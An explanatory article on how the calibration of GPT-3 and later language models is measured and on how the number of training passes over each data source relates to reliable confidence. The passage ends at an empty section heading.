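# Calibration of GPT-3 and other large language models: training epochs and the reliability of confidence

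## What calibration means and how a language model's confidence is read

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Likewise, a language model, a computer program that assigns probabilities to text, is calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% probability are correct. Researchers have applied this test to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI published in 2020, and to many models since. Their results vary with the model's training, the form of the prompt and how the experimenter extracts a probability.

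### Where the probabilities come from

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one and are called the next-token distribution. To produce an answer, the system draws a token from the distribution or takes the most likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation.

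The probabilities come from pretraining, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) to lower its log loss on a very large body of text. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and 4.6 if it was 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a high loss. An epoch is one full pass through a dataset. A training run of 0.44 epochs has used 44% of the dataset, and a run of three epochs has gone over all of it three times.

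A base model has had only pretraining. Most chat systems have also had post-training, such as training to follow instructions or reinforcement learning that rewards the answers human raters prefer. Few-shot prompting, unlike post-training, does not change the model's weights. The experimenter puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the question, and the model continues the pattern.

### Defining and measuring calibration

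The usual definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, best known for finding that the image classifiers of the day were overconfident. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p.

A model is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with confidence p, a share p is correct. If it makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, we expect 80 to be right. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) applied the same definition to GPT-3's answers to arithmetic questions.

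Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A single answer given at 80% confidence is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 80% was the wrong number. Calibration also depends on which questions the group is drawn from. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines it relative to a chosen distribution of questions and answers, such as a particular trivia test. Under this definition, a model can be calibrated on trivia and badly calibrated on arithmetic.

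To draw a reliability diagram, the experimenter sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the standard diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

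Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

ECE = Σ (bin size ÷ total) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 60% confidence. It gets 40 of the 90% answers and 30 of the 60% answers right. The 90% bin therefore has an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 0.10, while the 60% bin has an accuracy of 60% and no gap. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

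The Brier score does not use bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. In the example, each right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, while at 60% the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. The average over all 100 answers is 0.205. Like log loss, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probabilities. ECE is not a proper scoring rule.

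### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A model that gets half its questions wrong is still calibrated if it gives every answer 50% confidence. Giving every answer 100% confidence would make a model miscalibrated even if it got 95% of them right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) plotted calibration against accuracy for the tasks in BIG Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, and saw no noticeable correlation.

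Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones by confidence. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that only the order of the confidences matters, so rescaling them without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged.

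A model can easily be calibrated without discriminating at all between right and wrong answers. In the example above, where 70 of the 100 answers were right, replacing every confidence with 70% lowers the ECE from 0.05 to 0. But identical confidences are useless for deciding which answers to check. AUROC drops from about 0.62 to 0.5, and the Brier score worsens from 0.205 to 0.21. The problem is harder to spot when accuracy is high, because uniformly high confidence then looks well calibrated. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) acknowledges this weakness of ECE but still reports the metric.

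*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, a hypothetical estimator that gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. It separates the two perfectly, but its ECE is 0.25, far worse than that of the forecaster who always states the base rate. Whether the estimator is useful depends on the confidence a user requires. A user who accepts answers above 0.5 will accept all the right ones and none of the wrong ones, while a user who requires 0.9 will accept none at all.

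Current models show a similar mismatch. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 experimental results from biology and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Half the hypotheses were true, so always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. The two models ranked the hypotheses moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but neither had a Brier score significantly better than 0.25, because their probabilities were miscalibrated. Igoe and colleagues also fitted an order-preserving correction on questions with known answers. This removed most of the miscalibration but, because it preserved order, left the ranking unchanged.

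### What bins and small samples do to ECE

Binning can cause two opposite errors in the ECE. One is that wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose a bin holds 50 answers at 81% confidence, of which 46 are right, and 50 at 89% confidence, of which 39 are right. The model is underconfident by 11 points on the first group and overconfident by 11 points on the second, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so it adds nothing to the ECE. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes this problem in general terms.

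Narrow bins have the opposite problem. They hold few answers, so chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 70% confidence, exactly seven will be right only about 27% of the time, and the average gap will be about 11 percentage points. With 1,000 answers, the average gap would be a little over one point. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so these chance gaps can't cancel across bins, and a small sample makes a well-calibrated model look worse than it is.

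Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the effect by simulation. They gave an artificial, perfectly calibrated model the confidence distribution of a real image classifier, drew samples of 200 predictions and scored them with 15 bins of equal width. The measured error was systematically well above zero. In a further simulation, they needed more than 10,000 predictions to detect a calibration error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. Their version of the score squares the gaps, which gives large ones more weight. The best number of bins grew with the sample size, and bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less biased results than bins of equal width.

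Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so their ECEs are not comparable to the second decimal place. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recomputed the ECE of two language models on multilingual test questions with between 5 and 25 bins. With 10 or more bins, LLaMA-3's ECE in languages other than English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%. An error that large does not depend on the binning, but a difference between 0.02 and 0.04 on a few hundred questions could well depend on it.

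### Five readings of confidence

All of these measures require a confidence for each answer. There are at least five ways to get one from a language model, and they measure different things.

| Reading | How the experimenter obtains it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-letter probability | List the options in the prompt; take the token probability of "A", "B" and so on | The weight of one option against the others listed |
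| String probability | Multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer | The chance of this exact wording |
| Agreement among samples | Draw many answers; group them by meaning; take the share of the largest group | How consistently the model gives one answer |
| P(True) | Put the model's answer back in a prompt; take the probability of "True" | The probability the model gives to the answer being right |
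| Stated confidence | Ask for a percentage or a word such as "medium" | What the model writes about its confidence |

The most direct of these measures is the probability the model gives to an answer letter. Kadavath and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions, such as who was the first president of the United States, and took the model's probabilities for the letters labelling the options. Because one token stands for a whole answer, the next-token distribution is already a forecast over answers. But the forecast only compares the listed options, so a high probability for George Washington may mean only that the others, Barack Obama and Michael Jackson, are implausible. When the experimenters replaced the last option with "none of the above", which requires judging each remaining option by itself, both accuracy and calibration got worse.

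When a question has no listed options, the probability of the whole answer string can understate a model's confidence, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Nakkiran and colleagues use the example of the capital of France, to which a model might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives these strings probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15. The model then gives Paris a total probability of 95%, but the string "Paris" alone suggests 50% confidence, and "It's Paris" suggests 30%. The probability of a claim is the sum over all the strings that express it, so no single string can have a higher probability than the claim. String probability also tends to fall with length, so an answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a string probability of only 0.36.

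The string probability may be a good forecast of wording, which is what pretraining trains the model to predict, but it is not a forecast of whether the claim is true. Lin and colleagues grant that adding up the probabilities of a claim's paraphrases is sometimes feasible, but a complex claim has too many paraphrases to list, and it is not always clear what counts as one.

Sampling avoids the problem by letting the model produce the paraphrases. The experimenter asks the same question many times, has a second model group the answers by meaning, and takes the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. If this share matches accuracy across a set of questions, the model has semantic calibration. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that the method doesn't need token probabilities, which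 commercial systems often withhold. They also note that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement doesn't guarantee correctness.

Estimating confidence from repeated samples can also make it look too high. If a model is evenly split between two answers and the experimenter draws ten samples, the more frequent answer will have an average share of about 62%, not 50%, because chance usually puts one answer ahead. Wang and colleagues therefore pick the answer on one batch of samples and measure its share on another, though this underestimates confidence when the first batch picks an answer that isn't the model's most likely one. Ten samples also limit confidence estimates to steps of ten percentage points.

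This method also fails on questions with several right answers. One of the tasks that Lin and colleagues set GPT-3 was to name any prime number below 208. There are 46 of them, so a model that spread its answers evenly over all 46 would show about 2% agreement even though every answer was correct. P(True) can handle such cases. Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question with its own proposed answer, offer the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read the probability of (A). In principle, the answer's wording and the existence of other answers no longer matter, because the probability now concerns whether one claim is true. P(IK), short for "I know", is instead the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before any particular answer is proposed. Kadavath and colleagues had to train an extra output to obtain it.

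Stated confidence is part of the text a model generates. When a model writes "90%", the probability of those tokens is a different number from the 90% they express. Anyone can ask for stated confidence, and it can be used with any system that produces written output. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to give it. Its scale is less dependable. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats stated confidence as so often mis-scaled that it scores only the ranking. Each model that Igoe and colleagues tested gave about 13,000 stated probabilities but used fewer than 100 distinct values.

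The same model can thus get five different calibration results on the same questions. Results can also vary with the questions, even within one test. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a multilingual model tested in Portuguese had an ECE of 0.045 overall but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. The paper acknowledges that small-sample bias explains part of that gap, though the bias probably doesn't account for a sevenfold difference. A claim that GPT-3 or any other model is calibrated therefore needs to specify the text or questions, the format, and how confidence was read.

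## How often GPT-3 saw its training text

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from five sources. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the model, gives the size of each source, its weight in the training mixture and the number of epochs GPT-3 was trained on it.

| Source | Epochs over 300 billion training tokens | Weight in the mixture | Tokens in the dataset |
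|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 0.44 | 60% | 410 billion |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 billion |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 2.9 | 22% | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 billion |
| Wikipedia (English) | 3.4 | 3% | 3 billion |

The weights add up to 101%, presumably because of rounding. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens.

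None of GPT-3's five training sources was used for exactly one epoch, although people often describe its training that way. Common Crawl and Books2 hold 93% of the tokens, and the model saw less than half of each. WebText2, Books1 and Wikipedia hold the other 7% but supplied about a third of the training tokens, and the model went over them roughly two to three times. GPT-3 trained for about 0.6 epochs on average across the whole collection of 499 billion tokens.

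Still, the model saw most of its text only once. By the table's figures, it trained on roughly 238 billion distinct tokens, and about 204 billion of them (86%) came from Common Crawl and Books2, which it did not repeat.

Brown and colleagues don't say what share of the training tokens were repeats, but it can be estimated by counting everything after the first pass over a source as a repeat. The epoch column gives 1.9 × 19 billion repeated tokens for WebText2, 0.9 × 12 billion for Books1 and 2.4 × 3 billion for Wikipedia, a total of about 54 billion, or 18% of the 300 billion training tokens. The mixture weights give a somewhat higher figure. They imply 66 billion training tokens from WebText2, 24 billion from Books1 and 9 billion from Wikipedia, of which 65 billion are repeats, or about 22% of all training tokens.

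Most of the difference comes from the WebText2 row, whose figures are inconsistent. A weight of 22% means 66 billion tokens, and 66 billion divided by 19 billion is about 3.5 epochs, not 2.9. Rounding can't explain the gap, since even the most favourable unrounded values give 3.3. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), puts WebText2 at 22.9 billion tokens, and 66 divided by 22.9 is 2.9. The epoch column may therefore use the dataset's size before OpenAI removed duplicates, but this is a guess that neither paper confirms. With either size, about a fifth of GPT-3's training tokens were repeats and the rest were new to the model.

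### Why OpenAI repeated some sources

Brown and colleagues note that OpenAI could have trained its largest model on the raw Common Crawl, which had nearly a trillion words, without using any sequence twice. But they found that unfiltered or lightly filtered web text tended to be worse than curated collections, so they filtered Common Crawl heavily. They trained a classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from ordinary web pages, and kept mostly the pages it scored as similar to the curated text. This cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

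Brown and colleagues gave the sources they considered better more weight than their size alone would give them. WebText2 makes up under 4% of the collection but 22% of the training mixture. This weighting leads to overfitting, in which a model improves more at predicting its training text than at predicting new text. They accepted "a small amount of overfitting in exchange for higher quality training data".

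They had some reason to expect the amount to be small. Kaplan and colleagues had trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, by default for 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or nearly six passes over the dataset. They saw no overfitting, except possibly in the largest models. But GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger, and larger models can memorise more.

Brown and colleagues also took two steps to limit repetition. The first was to remove near-duplicate documents with MinHash, a technique that reduces each document to a short list of numbers (ten, in this case) so that documents with much text in common tend to share numbers. A computer can then find near-copies without comparing every pair of documents in full. They applied MinHash within each dataset and also removed WebText pages from Common Crawl. This shrank the data by an average of 10%.

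The second step was to sample without replacement, so no document repeated until the pass over its dataset was complete. This matters even for a dataset with less than one epoch. If OpenAI had sampled Common Crawl with replacement, 0.44 epochs would have covered only about 36% of its documents, and about a fifth of the draws would have been repeats. For WebText2, sampling with replacement would have left out about 5% of the documents and repeated about 7% of them six times or more. Without replacement, each document appears two or three times in 2.9 epochs.

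### Training loss against validation loss

Brown and colleagues checked for overfitting by comparing each model's log loss on the training data with its loss on a validation set, which was text of the same kind that they had kept out of training and checked for overlap with the training data. The training loss was somewhat lower for all the models. This gap could be a sign of memorisation, or the validation text could simply have been harder to predict.

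If memorisation caused the gap, it should widen as models get larger, because they can store more, and as training goes on, because they see more text again. If a difference in difficulty caused it, the gap should stay about the same. Brown and colleagues found that it grew only minimally with model size and training time, and concluded that most of it came from the difference in difficulty.

This is a reasonable test because the repeats began partway through training. If the mixture stayed constant, the model finished its first pass over WebText2 and Wikipedia about a third of the way through training, and over Books1 about halfway. Nearly a third of the tokens in the second half of training would then have been repeats, compared with none early on. Strong memorisation of the repeated text should have produced a growing gap.

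Mild memorisation might not have been visible in GPT-3's loss curves. If having seen a text before lowered its loss by 0.1, and a third of the tokens were repeats, the average training loss would fall by only 0.03, which is hard to see on a curve that covers the whole run. The curves also combine all five sources, so GPT-3 could have overfitted Wikipedia, the source it saw most often, even if the combined curves show little overfitting. The curves plot log loss, which doesn't directly measure whether GPT-3's answers to questions were calibrated.

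A second check by Brown and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They had tried to remove benchmark questions from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining was too expensive. So they flagged every test example that shared a long run of words with the training data and scored the model again on the rest. They flagged more than half the examples in a quarter of the benchmarks, but in most cases the scores barely changed. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, accuracy was three percentage points lower on the unflagged examples. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the flagged questions may have been easier.

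### Duplicates that the epoch counts leave out

The epoch column counts each copy of a text as a separate text, so it understates how often the model trained on any text that occurs more than once. If 50 pages in Common Crawl reproduce the same press release, a model trained for 0.44 epochs trains on that press release about 22 times.

OpenAI's deduplication would have caught nearly identical pages, but not a passage shared by otherwise different pages. Brown and colleagues found such passages when they searched for overlaps between benchmarks and training data. They ignored any run of 13 words that appeared in more than ten training documents, because most of these were common cultural phrases, legal boilerplate and similar text. In describing the deduplication, they mention removing only WebText pages from Common Crawl, so copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites may also have added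 to Wikipedia's 3.4 epochs.

Later work suggests how much repetition can survive deduplication. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes three rounds of deduplication that cut 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion, a reduction of 75%. This isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 10%, because the institute started from 104 crawls and OpenAI from 41, and repeated crawls of the same site produce many exact copies. The third round is more relevant to GPT-3. It looked for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes in the documents left after the first two rounds, and still removed 14% of the text.

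Even aggressive deduplication leaves near-duplicate documents, paraphrased templates and web pages with the same content in different words, according to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026). It is unknown how much of GPT-3's Common Crawl text was of this kind, so the figure of 0.44 epochs for that text is best read as a lower limit on how often the model saw anything widely copied.

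### What developers have disclosed since

Olmo 3's developers have published enough data to calculate the number of training passes over each source. The last column below gives this number, which is the source's tokens in the training mixture divided by its available tokens.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mixture | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
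| Scientific PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| GitHub code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

The pattern resembles GPT-3's, with about half a pass over the web and several passes over smaller sources. But the extra passes now go to code and mathematics, while Wikipedia gets less than one pass.

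Even with an average of 0.55 passes over the web, the model may have seen some pages more than once. The Olmo 3 team sorted web pages by topic and estimated quality, dropped the worst and repeated the best up to seven times. In their example, they discard the bottom 40% of pages and use the top 5% seven times. Two models with the same average can therefore differ greatly in how often individual pages were repeated during training.

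*K2-V2* (2025), the paper on another openly documented model, treats duplication as a sign of quality. It keeps one copy of each web document and gives it a weight that rises with the number of duplicates found, from 3 for a few copies to 10 for more than 1,000. English web documents with more than one copy make up about 37% of the training mixture, compared with 20% for those that occurred only once.

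Even a published epoch count can mislead when the dataset already contains deliberate repeats. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) trained their model, Soofi S, on about 20 trillion tokens from a pool of 23 trillion in its first phase, or 0.87 epochs. But the pool already included repeated copies of some sources, so the model could see a text several times in less than one epoch. Readers can estimate how often the model saw a text only because Droste and colleagues also list how many times they repeated each source.

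Some recent models were trained on most of their text more than once. Reflection trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were unique. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an average of 1.73 epochs, with 2.32 for code, 2.11 for science and technical text, 1.51 for English web pages and 0.71 for web pages in other languages. At least 42% of Beam's training tokens were therefore repeats, about twice GPT-3's share. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the first training stage ran for four epochs over about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, so three quarters of the tokens in that stage were repeats. The developers had found that several passes over good text could work better than one pass over a larger but worse collection. OpenAI made much the same choice in 2020.

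Most developers publish less than this. Droste and colleagues complain that most open releases include the model's weights and little more than a total token count. A total is not enough to calculate epochs, since 20 trillion tokens could be one pass over 20 trillion or four passes over 5 trillion. Developers of closed models generally disclose even less. In 2023, OpenAI withheld the size and make-up of GPT-4's training data, so outsiders can't produce a table for GPT-4 like the one OpenAI published for GPT-3.

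### Why models are making more passes

GPT-3 could leave more than half of its Common Crawl text unused partly because OpenAI then favoured a larger model over more data when allocating computing power. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that it was most efficient to train very large models on relatively little text and stop well before the loss levelled off. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Later research revised Kaplan and colleagues' advice, and Chudnovsky and colleagues use the now-common benchmark of 20 tokens per parameter. By that benchmark, a model of GPT-3's size would need 3.5 trillion tokens, or seven passes over OpenAI's entire collection.

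Training runs have grown much faster than the supply of curated text. Beam trained on about 79 times as many tokens as GPT-3. If Reflection had given WebText2 the same 22% weight that OpenAI did, Beam would have trained on it about 275 times.

In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) observes that most language-model pretraining still assumes a single pass over the text, but that people produce good text at a limited rate, so further growth increasingly requires repetition. Chudnovsky and colleagues write that developers have already exhausted the high-quality public text. Both papers make these claims in their introductions, based on earlier estimates. Judging by Olmo 3's figures, the shortage seems to be mainly of good text, since its developers repeated the best web pages and left many others unused.

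Developers have so far kept most repetition modest. The Olmo 3 team avoided repeating any category of text more than about four to seven times because the returns diminish quickly. Experiments on small models in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) suggest that a repeated token loses half its value after about four or five epochs when there are up to 20 training tokens per parameter.

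## Theory: why next-word training should give calibrated probabilities

Pretraining minimises log loss and has no separate target for calibration, but theory still gives a reason to expect calibrated probabilities. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model that gives 70% to things that happen 60% of the time has a higher loss than if it gave them 60%, and training should correct the mismatch. How far this reasoning holds depends on what the model can compute, whether it has seen the text before, and when its developers stop training.

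### What a wrong probability costs

Suppose a model gives probability p to an event that happens a share q of the time. Its expected log loss is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this function is (p − q) ÷ (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The loss is therefore lowest when p equals q.

If a model assigns a probability p of 70% to events that happen with a frequency q of 60%, its expected loss is 0.696 nats, the unit of log loss when the logarithms are natural. That is slightly worse than always assigning 50%, which gives a loss of 0.693. Lowering p to 60% brings the loss down to 0.673, a reduction of about 0.023 nats per prediction. The model can achieve this by assigning 60% wherever it used to assign 70%, without any more information about particular events.

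The possible reduction in loss shrinks roughly with the square of the error. A model that assigns 61% where 60% is right can reduce its loss by only about 0.0002 nats, a hundredth as much. Log loss therefore penalises miscalibration heavily only when it is large.

A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee a calibrated model, because training searches only among functions the model can compute. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to data. In its example, cases labelled 0 lie evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and cases labelled 1 lie evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a 1 is 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. A logistic curve can't follow these jumps, however much data it is fitted to. The logistic curve with the lowest log loss gives about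 79% at the point 0.9, where the true probability is 50%.

### Why a single pass protects against overconfidence

A large neural network is flexible enough to learn to assign 60% instead of 70% to predictions that are right 60% of the time. But it can also lower its loss by memorising the training text, which can make it overconfident about other text. Training on each text only once removes most of the benefit of memorising.

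In a single pass over the training data, each batch of text is new to the model. The training program computes the log loss on the batch before adjusting the weights, so if the text comes in random order, this loss is a fair estimate of the loss on new text. Each adjustment also lowers the loss on new text on average. What the model memorises from one batch helps later only if it also predicts other text. If the model starts to assign a probability of 70% where 60% is right, its loss on the next batches rises, and the adjustments that follow bring the probability back down.

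Training on the same text a second time weakens this protection. Suppose a web page gives an obscure person's birthday as 7 March. On the first pass, the model can do little better than spread its probability over all the dates in the year. On the second, it can lower its loss by recalling the date and giving it a probability of 90%. The extra confidence does no harm if it applies only to that person, but if it spreads to the birthdays of people who aren't in the training data, the loss on new text rises while the training loss falls.

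Błasiok and colleagues simplify their mathematics by assuming that training minimises the loss on the whole population of data, not on a limited sample. They call this reasonable for the many large language models trained for one epoch. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) supports the link to calibration with a proof that a two-class classifier that behaves alike on training and test data has a similar expected calibration gap on both.

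The argument requires text that is new to the model, and GPT-3's training met this condition only roughly because about a fifth of its training tokens were repeats. The argument also rules out only one cause of miscalibration, since a model that sees fresh text once can still be too small, or stop training too early, to learn the right probabilities.

### What happened to image classifiers

Image classifiers of the 2010s lacked this protection. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer network over more than 375 passes through CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. At pass 250, a planned cut in the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) lowered both the test error and the log loss on test images. The log loss then rose, while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

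Once such a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. This doesn't change which category it ranks first, so it can become overconfident without losing accuracy. Guo and colleagues conclude that the network traded reliable probabilities for higher accuracy. They don't claim to have established which features of modern networks cause the problem.

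Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, proposed a general bound. They began by splitting the calibration error on test data into two parts:

TestECE ≤ TrainECE + |TestECE − TrainECE|.

This is true by arithmetic. They then made two empirical claims about networks trained with log loss. One is that TrainECE is close to zero, even when the network still makes many mistakes on its training data. The other is the bound itself:

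|TestECE − TrainECE| ≤ |TestError − TrainError|.

Here "error" is the share of wrong answers. If a network gets 2% of its training images and 5% of its test images wrong, its test ECE should be no more than about 0.03. Carrell and colleagues state the bound informally, for "most supervised learning settings", and acknowledge that it isn't universally true. Because it is an upper limit, a network with a large gap between training and test error may still be calibrated.

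In their main experiment, they trained networks to tell cars from trucks using CIFAR-5m, a set of several million synthetic images. One network made 100 passes over 10,000 images, and the other saw a million images once each. The network with fresh images kept its test ECE at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of test errors. The network with repeated images also had an ECE below 0.05 early in training, when its test error was above 20%. Later, its ECE on the training images fell to zero, while its ECE on test images rose towards its test error. This is close to the most overconfident a network can be, since a network that is almost 100% confident in every answer has an ECE about equal to its share of wrong answers.

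The pattern fits the single-pass argument, but the evidence comes from images. The bound uses classification errors, so it doesn't apply directly to the small gap OpenAI found between GPT-3's training and validation log loss.

### Calibration as the absence of an easy gain

Błasiok and colleagues give a more general condition for calibration that doesn't directly depend on the number of passes over the training data. A loss is strictly proper if only the true probability minimizes its expected value. They start from the fact that, under such a loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its output would lower its expected loss.

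The function's only input is the predicted probability, so it can change every 70% to 60% but can't treat two 70% predictions differently. If events predicted at 70% happen 60% of the time, changing 70% to 60% lowers the loss. If they happen 70% of the time, no change can lower it, because the loss is proper. The function also can't improve the predictions of a forecaster who always states the base rate, because any other number would raise her expected loss.

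Real networks are at best nearly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version with quantities. They define the post-processing gap as the most that a smooth adjustment of the model's output could save in expected loss. They measure miscalibration with the smooth calibration error, which does the job of ECE without bins. For log loss and events with two outcomes, with both quantities defined on the log-odds scale, they prove that

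2 × (calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 4 × (calibration error).

The bound is nearly tight in the example of 70% and 60%, where a gap of 0.023 nats limits the calibration error to at most 0.106 and the actual error is 0.10. Guaranteeing an error of no more than 0.01 would require a gap of 0.0002 nats or less. A model that has made nearly all the easy gains in log loss can therefore still be off by a percentage point or two.

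This condition, called local loss optimality, is much weaker than requiring the best possible model. Błasiok and colleagues think modern networks plausibly meet it, because a few extra layers can make a smooth adjustment. If such an adjustment would noticeably lower the loss, further training or a slightly deeper network should achieve that reduction. Logistic regression can't add the layers, which explains why it fails in the example with the two jumps.

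They prove that the condition holds for an idealised procedure that finds the best possible trade-off between loss and model complexity. They only conjecture that it holds for stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method that developers actually use, and they call this conjecture "informal and speculative".

### From tokens to meanings

Log loss scores predictions of individual tokens, so we would naturally expect token probabilities to be calibrated. It is less obvious why the share of sampled answers with the same meaning should match how often those answers are correct. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by extending the theory of local loss optimality from single predictions to whole answers.

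Suppose a model gives one meaning a total probability of 70% on a set of questions, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. On one of these questions, the 70% might consist of three wordings with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 10%. The model could multiply each of these by 0.64 and then rescale all its answers to add up to 100%. This would give the three wordings about 34%, 17% and 9%, or 60% in total. Applying this correction across the whole set lowers the log loss by the same 0.023 nats per answer as in the simple example, however many wordings there are. The log loss of an answer is the sum of the log losses of its tokens, so training on tokens rewards the correction even though it concerns meanings.

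But the model writes one token at a time and never outputs the 70%. To make a particular answer less likely, it has to change the probabilities of its first token, so it needs some internal estimate of how likely each answer is before it writes anything. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that a base model will be calibrated over meanings if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. It doesn't have to be able to identify the correct answer. The three steps of their argument have different degrees of support.

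| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict its own distribution of answers, correcting its confidence is easy to learn | Partly proved: a small circuit added to the model can make the correction, but there is no proof that training finds it |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned correction that would lower log loss | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker statement about ideal training of slightly larger networks |
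| A model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such correction would lower its log loss | Proved in both directions |

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that training will find the available saving. If an answer has 20 tokens, a saving of 0.023 nats is about 0.001 nats per token, and training has to find it among all the other ways of predicting text better. Correcting smaller errors saves even less. The theory also covers only the model's confidence in its most likely answer. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect the probabilities of all the possible answers to be jointly calibrated, because the necessary set of corrections is too large to learn.

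The theory makes predictions that could fail. A base model should be calibrated when it answers a factual question directly, whether in one word or a full sentence. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration when a model works through a mathematical problem in writing, because the model usually can't predict its final answer before it has done the working. It also gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which doesn't minimise log loss. Measurements by Nakkiran and colleagues largely agree with these predictions. Preetum Nakkiran also co-wrote the papers by Carrell and colleagues and by Błasiok and colleagues, so the three papers are not independent confirmations.

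### When developers stop training

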